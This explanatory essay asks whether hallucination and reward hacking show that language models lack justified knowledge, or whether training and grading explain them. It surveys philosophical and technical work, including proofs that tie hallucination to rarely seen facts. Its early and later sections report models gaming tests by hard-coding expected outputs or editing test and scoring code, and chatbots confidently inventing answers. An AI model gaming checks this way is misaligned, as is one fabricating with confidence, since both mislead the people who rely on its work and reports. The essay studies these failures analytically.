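# Do reward hacking and hallucination show that language models lack justified knowledge, or does ordinary training explain them?

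## What hallucination, reward hacking and justified knowledge are

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do coding assistants. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. Reward hacking is earning a high score from a reward or a test without achieving what its designers wanted. One view is that both failures are signs that language models have no justified knowledge, so even their true statements are something like lucky guesses. A rival view is that the failures result from how developers train and grade the models.

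### One case of each

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered in November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and called it one of the most common meanings. Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this was a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not even contain a word beginning with B. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that maps the variation among several genomes at once (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024). None of the chatbots abstained, the usual term for declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

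The case of reward hacking comes from *ImpossibleBench*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks along with the tests that would score their code. Each test runs the code and compares its output with an expected value. The researchers had altered the tests so that at least one contradicted the written description of the task, which meant that a program that followed the description could not pass. They told the models to prioritize the description. On a task from Sphinx, a tool that generates software documentation, GPT-4.1 passed anyway by writing code that checked for a method name used in the test and returned the exact string the test expected. Zhong and colleagues call this special-casing. Their toy example is a function that checks whether a number is prime, with an extra line that classifies 7 as not prime because an altered test expects that answer.

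How often this happens depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 passed the doctored tests in 76% of one set of tasks, drawn from real software projects, and in 2.9% of another, drawn from programming contests. Models also cheat more on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three commercial coding assistants on 145 sound contest problems and found hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Code, 0.7% of those by OpenAI's Codex and none by Google's Gemini CLI. On nine further problems, whose tests contained mistakes or rejected some correct solutions, the assistants hard-coded answers to three, four and two problems respectively. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the results fit those of Zhong and colleagues, since the assistants rarely cheated on problems they could solve honestly. Models also use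 techniques other than special-casing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that sometimes raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code itself.

### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training procedure feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Repeated over enormous amounts of text, this yields a program that assigns a probability to any passage by multiplying the probabilities of its parts:

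p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a request, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each one, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. In reinforcement learning from human ratings, people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. Since people cannot read millions of answers, developers usually train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, and that model does most of the scoring. In reinforcement learning from automatic checks, a program scores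 the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how this works for coding tasks. The model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault, and it is counted as having solved the task if its code passes a hidden set of tests.

In each of these arrangements, training optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designers want. Raters' approval stands in for truth and usefulness, and passed tests stand in for a working program. R(y) is the proxy reward of an output y, and U(y) is how well y serves the designers' goal. Training pushes R upwards, and the designers get what they wanted as long as U rises with it. A reward hack is an output with a high R and a low U.

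Reward hacking is older than language models. Gabor and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that evolved software by trial and selection. Its task was to sort a list, but the test checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg returned an empty list, which counts as ordered, so R was perfect and U was zero. Hardly anyone would explain this result by GenProg's beliefs about lists.

### Knowledge and justification

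The kind of knowledge at issue is knowing that something is so, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, as distinct from knowing how to do something. The textbook definition has three parts. A person knows a claim if

- the claim is true,
- the person believes it, and
- the person's belief has a justification.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues trace the idea that knowledge needs some kind of justification back at least to Plato in *Defining Knowledge* (2024). In their example, Mary thinks there are five oranges on the table because she has counted them, and there are five, so she knows it. If she had guessed "five" with her eyes shut, she would still have been right, but she would not have known. Justification is whatever distinguishes knowing from guessing correctly, perhaps good evidence or a reliable way of forming the belief.

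In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. Fierro and colleagues retell a well-known case of this kind. John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. John's belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he is right by luck, and most philosophers deny that he knows there is a sheep in the field.

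Justification does not guarantee truth either. Fierro and colleagues also use an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because someone fabricated the evidence. The judge's belief is false, but few would call it unjustified. So one false statement does not show that the speaker lacked justification. A true statement can also be unjustified. If one of the three chatbots had produced "PanGenome Graph Builder" by stringing likely words together, nobody would have recorded a hallucination, but the answer would have had no better grounds than the other two. An argument that hallucination shows a lack of justification therefore has to be about how the model arrives at its answers, including the true ones.

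Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists require the believer to have access to reasons for it, and on a strict version she must be able to cite them. Reliabilists require only that the belief come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. They disagree, for example, about someone who recognises voices on the telephone almost without error but has no idea how she does it. A reliabilist counts her belief about who is calling as justified, while an internalist requires something more, such as her awareness that she has usually been right before.

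Each side can point to problem cases for the other. Small children seem to know a good deal that they can't defend, and most adults know that Berlin is a capital but have forgotten where they learned it. These cases count against a strict requirement that people be able to cite reasons for what they know. A problem case for reliabilism is a man who has an accurate sixth sense but no evidence that he has it. A reliable process produces his beliefs, but to him they are hunches, and it seems careless of him to trust them. Reliabilists also have to decide how broadly to describe a process. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely err on country capitals, so "answering questions about capitals" may be a reliable process even if "answering factual questions" is not. People also disagree about whether words like "belief" fit a language model at all, and the philosophers and computer scientists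 whom Fierro and colleagues surveyed favoured different definitions of knowledge.

### Calibration, and why it is not knowledge

Some of the evidence about language models concerns calibration, which is how closely stated or implied probabilities match how often things turn out true. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, an analogy inspired by the statistician A. P. Dawid. The weakest requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter requirement is that it rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability.

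Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster never looks at the sky and announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days when she gives that forecast. Another forecaster studies the pressure charts. He announces 90% on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. He announces 10% on the other 150 days, and it rains on 15. He is also perfectly calibrated, but only his forecasts help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

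The two forecasters differ in the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. This is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the forecaster who ignores the sky and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the one with the charts. Calibration alone therefore doesn't distinguish someone who knows only how often it rains from someone who can often predict which days it will rain.

The same gap exists for language models, and Kalai and colleagues give two extreme examples. A model that spread its probability evenly over every possible text would pass the weak calibration test they use in their mathematics, without any knowledge of the language. A model that answered every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. But if a model's probabilities are roughly calibrated and also distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, it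 could use a low probability as a signal to abstain.

### The two accounts and three questions

According to the epistemic account, these failures show that models lack justification for what they say or do. On this view, the chatbots in the PGGB example had no grounds for favouring their answers over countless other strings of words, yet gave them as confidently as they state facts. Similarly, OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. A speaker with real grounds for one title would be unlikely to offer the other two. The account also applies to reward hacking, because a passed test is normally a reason to believe that a program works. When GPT-4.1 wrote the expected string into its code, the test still passed, but the pass no longer supported that belief.

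The training account is the view that objectives, data, grading and calibration explain both failures. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates statistical pressure towards error on facts that have little support in the data, even if the data contain no mistakes, and that most prominent benchmarks then reward guessing. OpenAI gives the example of a birthday, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none. The explanation of reward hacking starts from the fact that "Reinforcement learning optimises the reward" (*Avalon-M1*, 2026), whether or not the reward matches what the designer intended. Developers have seen this in their own systems, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that training can reinforce reward hacking and so raise a model's scores without improving its work. Gui calls reward hacking a "learned shortcut". Kalai and colleagues go beyond a causal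 claim when they call hallucination an unintended outcome of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

Asking whether ordinary training explains these failures combines two questions that are easier to judge separately. The first is what in a model's history causes the failures, which researchers can investigate by changing the data, the objective or the grader and observing the results. The second is what the failures reveal about the model as it is now, specifically whether anything in it distinguishes well-supported answers from guesses, and whether that distinction affects what it says. An account of the causes may bear on the second question without settling it. For example, explaining how a student came to memorise an answer key accounts for the exam result, but the student still understands the subject poorly.

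Whether training can remove these failures is a separate question from whether models have justified knowledge. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That may well be right, but a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, and it would know nothing. Reward hacking can also be prevented without adding knowledge. A stricter checker would have stopped GenProg from returning empty lists without improving its grasp of sorting.

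## The case that these failures show missing justification

Defenders of the epistemic account argue that hallucinations show how a language model arrives at everything it produces, and that nothing in this process gives it grounds for its answers, even when they are correct.

The authors who hold this view don't set it out step by step. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A statement expresses knowledge only if grounds that bear on its truth helped to produce it.
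2. Training selects a model's outputs for being plausible text or for earning reward, and neither is a ground for thinking a statement true.
3. The same process produces a model's true statements and its false ones.
4. The hallucinated statements come about without grounds that bear on their truth.
5. So the true statements come about without such grounds too, and they are not knowledge.

Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, philosophers at the University of Tennessee, argue in a guest article for VentureBeat that language models lack justified knowledge. They borrow a case from the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara. Travellers looking for water walk towards a mirage and happen to find water under a rock when they get there. They were right that there was water there, but they didn't know it. Kallay and Gehrman compare a chatbot's true answer to the mirage. Good evidence for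 the answer probably exists somewhere in the training data, like the water under the rock, but on their view it played no part in producing the answer. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't help, they add, because it produces those in the same way, as text that resembles a justification.

The comparison fits the person reading the answer better than it fits the model. The believer in a Gettier case has some justification, and the travellers have one because they see what looks like water. A reader who trusts a fluent answer is in a similar position. If the model has no justification at all, its true answers are lucky guesses. The hidden water also has no influence on the mirage, whereas the training text shaped the model that gave the answer. Kallay and Gehrman must therefore also claim that the text shaped the model only as a pattern of words and never as evidence. Most of the epistemic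 account depends on that claim, and its defenders argue for it in different ways.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that someone produces without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a student bluffing through an essay on a book he hasn't read can ignore the truth, though some of what he writes may be correct. Hicks and his co-authors call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" if he doesn't.

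In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths. If it has some, they presumably match what its developers built it to do, which is to produce convincing text. Lacking the intention to convey truths isn't enough for bullshit, since a rock lacks it too, but ChatGPT also produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions. They object to the word "hallucination" on the same grounds, because it suggests that a normally accurate kind of perception has gone wrong. They argue that ChatGPT does the same thing when it produces a falsehood as when it produces a truth, so it is bullshitting even when it is right.

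They concede that true sentences may be likelier continuations of a text than false ones if human writers are right more often than chance. This could make a chatbot fairly accurate, but they reply that good bullshit often contains some truth. A reliabilist could go further and call the chatbot's statements justified, since she requires only that the process behind them produce mostly true statements.

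Indifference to truth is also different from a lack of justification. A bored railway clerk may not care whether anyone catches the 9:15, but if he has just read the timetable, he knows when it leaves. Premise 2 therefore requires that models lack both concern for truth and any source of justification like the timetable.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Hicks and his co-authors focus mostly on next-word prediction. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, blames a later stage, reinforcement learning from human ratings. According to DeVilling, people comparing two answers tend to prefer the fuller, more confident one and mark down an admission of ignorance. Training then makes confident assertion more likely, whether or not the model has anything to support it.

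In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot gives the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. When the user points out that it has no access to live data, the chatbot apologises and admits that it should not have given a time. DeVilling takes this as a sign that fluency is the default and that honesty needs prompting. That may be right, but a chatbot that had merely learned to agree with its users would also have apologised.

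DeVilling makes no claim that models have beliefs, and asks instead whether an output works as a claim to knowledge. "Your package arrives Tuesday" works as one, and if the system has no tracking data, the claim is unjustified. Calibration doesn't cure this. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", its users have no warning about the 15 wrong ones. DeVilling proposes a ratio to capture the mismatch:

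Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A Φ near 1 means the wording fits the evidence, and a Φ well above 1 means the wording claims too much. If a flat assertion counts as 1 and the evidence supports it to degree 0.7, Φ is about 1.4. DeVilling offers the ratio as an ideal and admits that measuring the denominator, the degree of support, is an unsolved problem. The usual measures are inadequate. For example, how well a statement fits the training text is a poor measure of how well evidence supports it.

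The paper reports no new experiments, so its claim about what raters prefer depends on other people's studies. In its trivia example, a model has 70% confidence in some answers and 95% in others. The model therefore distinguishes weaker answers from stronger ones internally, which contradicts other versions of the epistemic account, but its wording doesn't convey the difference to the reader.

### No line between true and false continuations

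Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the clearest statement of premise 3. They describe text generation as a random walk, in which the model draws each new token from its probability distribution given the text so far, cₜ:

wₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | cₜ)

Developers can make the model always choose the most likely token, or raise its "temperature", which gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Neither setting adds a check against the world. "PanGenome Graph Builder" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy" are both outputs the same probabilities can produce, and the authors see "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". A true answer appears when the probabilities happen to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains it. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, which on this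 view makes them more fluent but gives them no means of evaluating claims.

How far this supports the conclusion depends on how broadly we describe the process that produces a model's answers. Reliabilists already face this difficulty with country capitals. "Drawing from a distribution" describes every answer a model gives, but the distribution may be far more reliable on some questions than on others.

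Besides pointing to random sampling, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors compare human judgment with text generation at seven stages and find what they call a fault line at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. Grounding differs, for instance, because a person can hear a threat in a speaker's voice, while a model receives only the transcript. Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, matters most for hallucination. People notice conflicts in their evidence, estimate how sure they are and sometimes withhold judgment. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors hold that language models lack this monitoring, and that when a model produces the words "I'm not sure", the words do not reflect any internal signal of confidence.

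They use the name "Epistemia" for the resulting condition, in which plausible wording replaces the evaluation of evidence and users feel they know something without having done the work. They hold that the condition persists even when a system's answers are accurate and calibrated. Epistemia combines a claim about what models lack with a claim about what happens to the people who rely on them, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. A reply, *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), calls it a sound warning built on the wrong comparison. The reply accepts that text can have the form of knowledge without the practices that normally establish warrant, and places this point in a wider account of how technology mediates those practices.

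### The reply to OpenAI

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) also deny that models can monitor themselves, and they use this point to argue against OpenAI's explanation of hallucination. They respond to four of OpenAI's claims.

- OpenAI holds that models hallucinate because graders reward guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that guessing implies an alternative, and a transformer, the network design behind current language models, has none. It has to compute a next token.
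- OpenAI holds that models can learn to represent their uncertainty and abstain. They reply that a token's probability reflects how common a pattern is in text. A low probability marks a lack of precedent, and they deny that this amounts to the model recognising its own ignorance.
- OpenAI holds that better benchmarks would encourage abstention. They reply that "I don't know" would then be one more learned phrase, which the model would produce in contexts resembling those where training had rewarded it.
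- OpenAI holds that hallucination is not inherent. They reply that it follows from the need to continue a text, the lack of any contact with the world, an internal space built from word associations, and the pressure to stay coherent when patterns run out.

All four replies rest on the charge that OpenAI makes a category error by applying words like "knowledge" and "uncertainty" to a system that has only associations between tokens. Such a model places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the words occur together, regardless of how the men and the city were related. These associations lead to correct answers on well-covered subjects, but on thinly covered ones, such as the life of an obscure scholar, the model fills the gaps with invented detail. Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that it cannot detect when it has moved from one kind of subject to the other, because a state of not knowing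 "has no internal correlate".

The first reply proves little. "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens, so a model can abstain while computing a next token at every step, as stated in the third reply. The argument therefore depends on the second reply. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that the model gets a weaker signal on thinly covered subjects. If weak signals accompany errors often enough, training could teach the model to abstain when the signal is weak. A reliabilist might accept this as a modest form of self-monitoring, while an internalist could agree with them that a statistical signal is not an awareness of ignorance. But Ackermann and Emanuilov go further than either position requires by predicting that no change of rewards will produce dependable abstention. They cite their experiments with an external fact-checker, the Licensing Oracle, as evidence that only outside validation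 can.

### Knowledge that does not govern behaviour

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have knowledge, because they answer many questions correctly and would have answered differently if the facts had been different. Broersen thinks the traditional conditions of justification and belief fit machines poorly, and uses "knowledge" in the looser sense in which a book contains it. But Broersen denies that this knowledge governs what a chatbot does. Programmers of older knowledge-based systems explicitly linked the two, so that changing the stored knowledge would change the behaviour.

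Chess is the main example. A chatbot will correctly list the rules when asked, including some that many amateurs don't know, and will play a reasonable game until it suddenly makes an illegal move. Broersen argues that the model learns the rules from texts about chess and the moves from records of games, and that nothing in the model connects the two. Similarly, a chatbot may apologise for a mistake and then repeat it.

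Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on books that state the rules of chess wrongly but print games played by the correct rules. The model would learn to recite the false rules and play by the true ones, and nothing in it would register the conflict. Broersen concludes that ordinary models have the same disconnect, which stays hidden because the people who wrote their training texts mostly act on what they know.

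This doesn't follow, because the thought experiment shows only that next-token training does not guarantee a link between stated knowledge and behaviour. A model trained on consistent texts might still acquire one, perhaps because the link helps it predict those texts. Broersen also concedes in a footnote that developers' written instructions to a chatbot give declarative knowledge a way to affect behaviour, though they introduce further disconnects.

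Hallucination is even weaker evidence for Broersen's position than the chess case. Broersen argues that what a chatbot has already said places no limit on how it continues, so an answer that moves beyond familiar material keeps going. But Broersen also treats a chatbot's factual statements as the measure of what it knows, and holds that truth-telling is the one kind of behaviour where a disconnect is impossible. The PGGB answers were factual statements, so by that measure they are part of what the chatbots "know", and there is no separate knowledge from which they could be disconnected.

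### Where the two accounts overlap

Several of these positions partly rely on training to explain the failures. DeVilling blames raters' rewards and proposes rewarding "I don't know" when a model has little support for an answer, which is close to OpenAI's remedy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe hallucination as a consequence of maximising next-token probability, and they cite theoretical work by Adam Kalai, a leading proponent of the training account. Hicks and colleagues base their claim that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth on the purpose for which developers designed and trained it.

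Even Ackermann and Emanuilov, who set out to refute OpenAI, expect hallucinations where training data are sparse. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining. Ackermann and Emanuilov neglect this half of the training account by treating OpenAI's explanation as one about incentives.

The sharpest disagreement over remedies is therefore among those who think these failures show missing justification. DeVilling argues that different rewards would fix the problem, while Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that rewards change only the style of the output, not the source of hallucination.

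### Extending the argument to reward hacking

The published case rests mainly on hallucination. DeVilling comes closest to reward hacking, because a rater's approval is a proxy reward. A fabricated answer that a rater prefers to an honest "I don't know" is a hallucination and a reward hack at once. For programming and other tasks with automatic checks, the following argument is a reconstruction along the same lines:

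1. A model knows that its answer is right only if whatever makes the answer right helped to produce it.
2. A grader rewards any output that passes its check, by whatever route the model reached it.
3. So training can strengthen routes that bypass what makes an answer right, as long as they lead to a pass.
4. A pass therefore does not show that the model grasps why its answer is right, even when it is.

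Suppose a grader tests a prime-checking function on ten numbers. One program divides each number by smaller ones and checks for a remainder of zero. Another contains a list of the ten numbers with the expected answers. Both pass every test and receive the full proxy reward R, so a training procedure that receives only the score has no basis for distinguishing them. Yet on an eleventh number, the first program is still right, while the second has no stored answer.

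This conclusion is weaker than the one about hallucination. Even if a pass is poor evidence of understanding, the model may still understand the task perfectly well. To show that genuine solutions also lack grounds, a defender of the epistemic account would need a counterpart to premise 3 of the original argument: that the same process produces both genuine solutions and programs that only match the tests. In one sense it does, since the same model writes both. But the programs differ, and anyone who reads the code can see which one computes the answer. The coding assistants that Gabor and colleagues tested also rarely hard-coded answers on sound problems, so hard-coding cannot explain most of their successes.

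Broersen's position suggests a different extension, in which a model might correctly describe what a task requires and then write code that defeats its purpose, much as a chatbot recites the rules of chess and then breaks them. The failure would be a mismatch between the model's knowledge and its behaviour, and the model could still have excellent grounds for its description of the task.

### What each version predicts

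Some of these authors state predictions outright, and others hold positions that imply them. The table gives a testable consequence of each version of the case and a result that would count against that version.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to truth (Hicks and colleagues) | Connecting a model to databases makes its answers more convincing but doesn't stop it from fabricating | Models that consult sources dependably convey what the sources contain |
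| Borrowed justification (VentureBeat) | The reasons a model gives play no part in producing its answers | Changing the reasons changes the answers in the appropriate way |
| Rewards for confidence (DeVilling) | Rewarding justified admissions of ignorance reduces confident fabrication, at some cost in users' ratings | Fabrication stays the same after the rewards change |
| Epistemia (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Models have no internal signal of likely error, and greater scale doesn't supply one | A signal inside the model predicts its errors, including on unfamiliar questions |
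| No representation of ignorance (Ackermann and Emanuilov) | Training cannot produce abstention that is reliable outside familiar contexts | A model trained to abstain does so accurately on new subjects, without an outside checker |
| Disconnected knowledge (Broersen) | More training hides mismatches between statements and behaviour without removing their cause, and mismatches are most visible in ethical conduct | Teaching a model a new rule as a statement changes what it does, without examples of the behaviour |
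| Reward-hacking extension | Programs that pass a grader's tests often fail when the inputs change but the task stays the same | Passing programs work equally well on inputs the grader never used |

The same result can support one version of the case and undermine another. An internal signal that reliably predicted errors would refute Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that models cannot represent their own uncertainty. It would fit DeVilling's account, in which a well-calibrated model's wording hides its uncertainty. It would hardly affect the claim of Hicks and his co-authors, because a system can track its errors without caring about truth.

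Epistemia is the hardest diagnosis to refute, since its proponents expect it to persist even in accurate, calibrated systems. They propose tests of the process behind an answer, such as whether a model withholds judgment when it should, whether its conclusions respond to changes in causes, and whether those conclusions survive when familiar correlations break down. But they do not specify what results would lead them to withdraw the diagnosis.

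## How training and grading produce hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a language model would state falsehoods if its training data contained none. One of their examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write sentences like this. But if the same software wrote such sentences itself, combining plausible people, dishes and restaurants, nearly all of them would be false. Pretraining rewards the kind of prediction a keyboard needs, and developers then use the resulting model to write.

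Kalai and Vempala call facts like what Wilkins had for lunch arbitrary, because no rule lets anyone work them out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow rules that a model can learn from examples. Their result covers only arbitrary facts, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic ones wrong. The result doesn't depend on the model being a transformer or producing text one token at a time. If Kalai and Vempala are right, any system that fits the same data closely enough will face the same pressure to hallucinate, whereas Ackermann and Emanuilov trace hallucination to the transformer's design.

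The models in the earlier work generated text without a prompt and never abstained. Kalai and colleagues added prompts and abstention in the later work, released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They also derived the earlier result from a more general one that links writing true statements to recognising them.

### From writing text to judging it

The general result starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of texts that contain errors. The training data come from a probability distribution p that never produces an error. The model learns its own distribution, p̂, from a finite sample of that data. Its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

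Kalai and colleagues then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, which appear in the same proportions as in p. The other half are errors, each equally likely to appear. The task is to label every item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and to label it an error otherwise. The share of items that this rule labels wrongly is err_iiv. Theorem 1 holds for every model:

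err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for most facts, since a person has one birthday and 364 dates that are not her birthday. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

Here p(T) is the share of real text that falls in T, and p̂(T) is the share of the model's own output that does.

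The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. Above the threshold, the rule's only mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. So above the threshold, the model generates errors at least twice as often as the rule mislabels items.

Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid texts that it labels as errors. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the share of real text below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The share of the model's output below the threshold differs from this by δ. Only a little of that output can be valid, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

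For example, suppose 1,000 people are equally likely to come up in real text, and each has 365 possible birthday statements, one of them true. There are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The training sample contains the birthdays of only 500 people, and the model gives each of those 500 true statements a probability of 1/1,000. It also reserves 1/1,000 for each of the other people, but it has to spread this evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold.

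When used as a classifier, this model mislabels half of the valid texts and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 0.25. Half of real text and half of the model's output lie above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.497. The model's actual error rate is 0.5 × 364/365, or about 0.499.

A second model, trained on the same sample, could put 99% of its probability on the 500 birthdays in that sample and spread the remaining 1% over the other people. It is no better at Is-It-Valid, but only about 1% of its statements are false. The theorem allows this because δ has risen to 0.49. The second model has learned no more than the first, but it makes fewer errors because almost all its statements are about people whose birthdays were in the sample.

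### Why pretraining favours the model that errs more

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. Cross-entropy gets very large if the model assigns a tiny probability to a text that occurs. With natural logarithms, the first birthday model has a cross-entropy of about 9.86, and the second has about 11.47, because it gave almost no probability to half of the true statements in real text. Pretraining therefore favours the model that is wrong half the time over the one that is wrong 1% of the time.

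Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If L is the cross-entropy, its rate of change at s = 1 is

dL/ds = p̂(T) − p(T)

and the size of this is δ. If δ is not zero, then moving s slightly up or down would reduce the cross-entropy, so training still has an easy improvement to make. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment and that training has come close to a minimum. It gives a good reason to expect a small δ after pretraining, though the value in any particular model is something researchers would have to measure. They could do so by comparing how often training texts and generated texts exceed the threshold.

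δ only compares how much real text and how much generated text lie above a single threshold, so a small δ is different from well-judged confidence in an answer. The first birthday model has both. For a person whose birthday it has never seen, it correctly gives each date a probability of 1/365. Yet half of its statements are false, because sampling from those probabilities still produces one definite date.

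The evidence usually cited to show that pretrained models are calibrated concerns their confidence. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala use the same charts but note that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which applies to the pieces of information in a text rather than to its tokens. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, have well-calibrated token probabilities but mostly write gibberish.

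A model that rarely makes errors about facts it could not have learned must have a large calibration error, δ. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect post-training to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. They deny that hallucination is inevitable, although other researchers have published proofs that it is.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 leaves the size of err_iiv open, and Theorem 3 estimates it for arbitrary facts. Facts are arbitrary when the correct answer to each question c is chosen at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Each of the N training examples pairs a question with either the correct answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if exactly one example gives its answer, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. For example, if ten training examples give Einstein's birthday five times,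 Marie Curie's three times and those of two strangers once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though the strangers are half of the people.

If E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, then with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.2, that every question has 364 wrong dates, and that there are 100 million training examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. So the model's error rate on birthdays is at least about 0.18 − δ. The data have to be plentiful for the theorem to say much. With a million examples, the minimum drops to about 0.08 − δ, and with ten thousand it is below zero.

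Kalai and colleagues also construct a perfectly calibrated model to show that this minimum cannot be raised much. The model memorises every answer in the training data, abstains at the same rate as in the data, and otherwise picks a random date for people whose birthdays it has never seen. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most about 0.201.

This model makes no mistakes on the singletons themselves. The singleton rate matters because it is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked a question that the training data never answered. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one training example at random, the chance that its question is new to the remaining data equals the singleton rate.

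The other step in the proof shows that no classifier can do better than chance, on average, on those unseen questions. Nothing in the training depended on their correct answers, so we can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The true birthday and a random wrong date are then both random dates, and any classifier will mislabel them half the time on average. Unseen questions therefore contribute about half of their share to err_iiv. Theorem 1 doubles this to the whole share, which is roughly the singleton rate.

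Nearly every country's capital, by contrast, appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful minimum on the error rate. This is consistent with the models' good record on capitals, though it does not guarantee correct answers.

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training data would not remove the minimum, because Theorem 3 allows for any number of them. When someone writes "I don't know" online, the phrase reflects what that person doesn't know, and a calibrated model learns to write it about as often as people do. This doesn't teach the model to write it more often about the birthdays missing from its own data.

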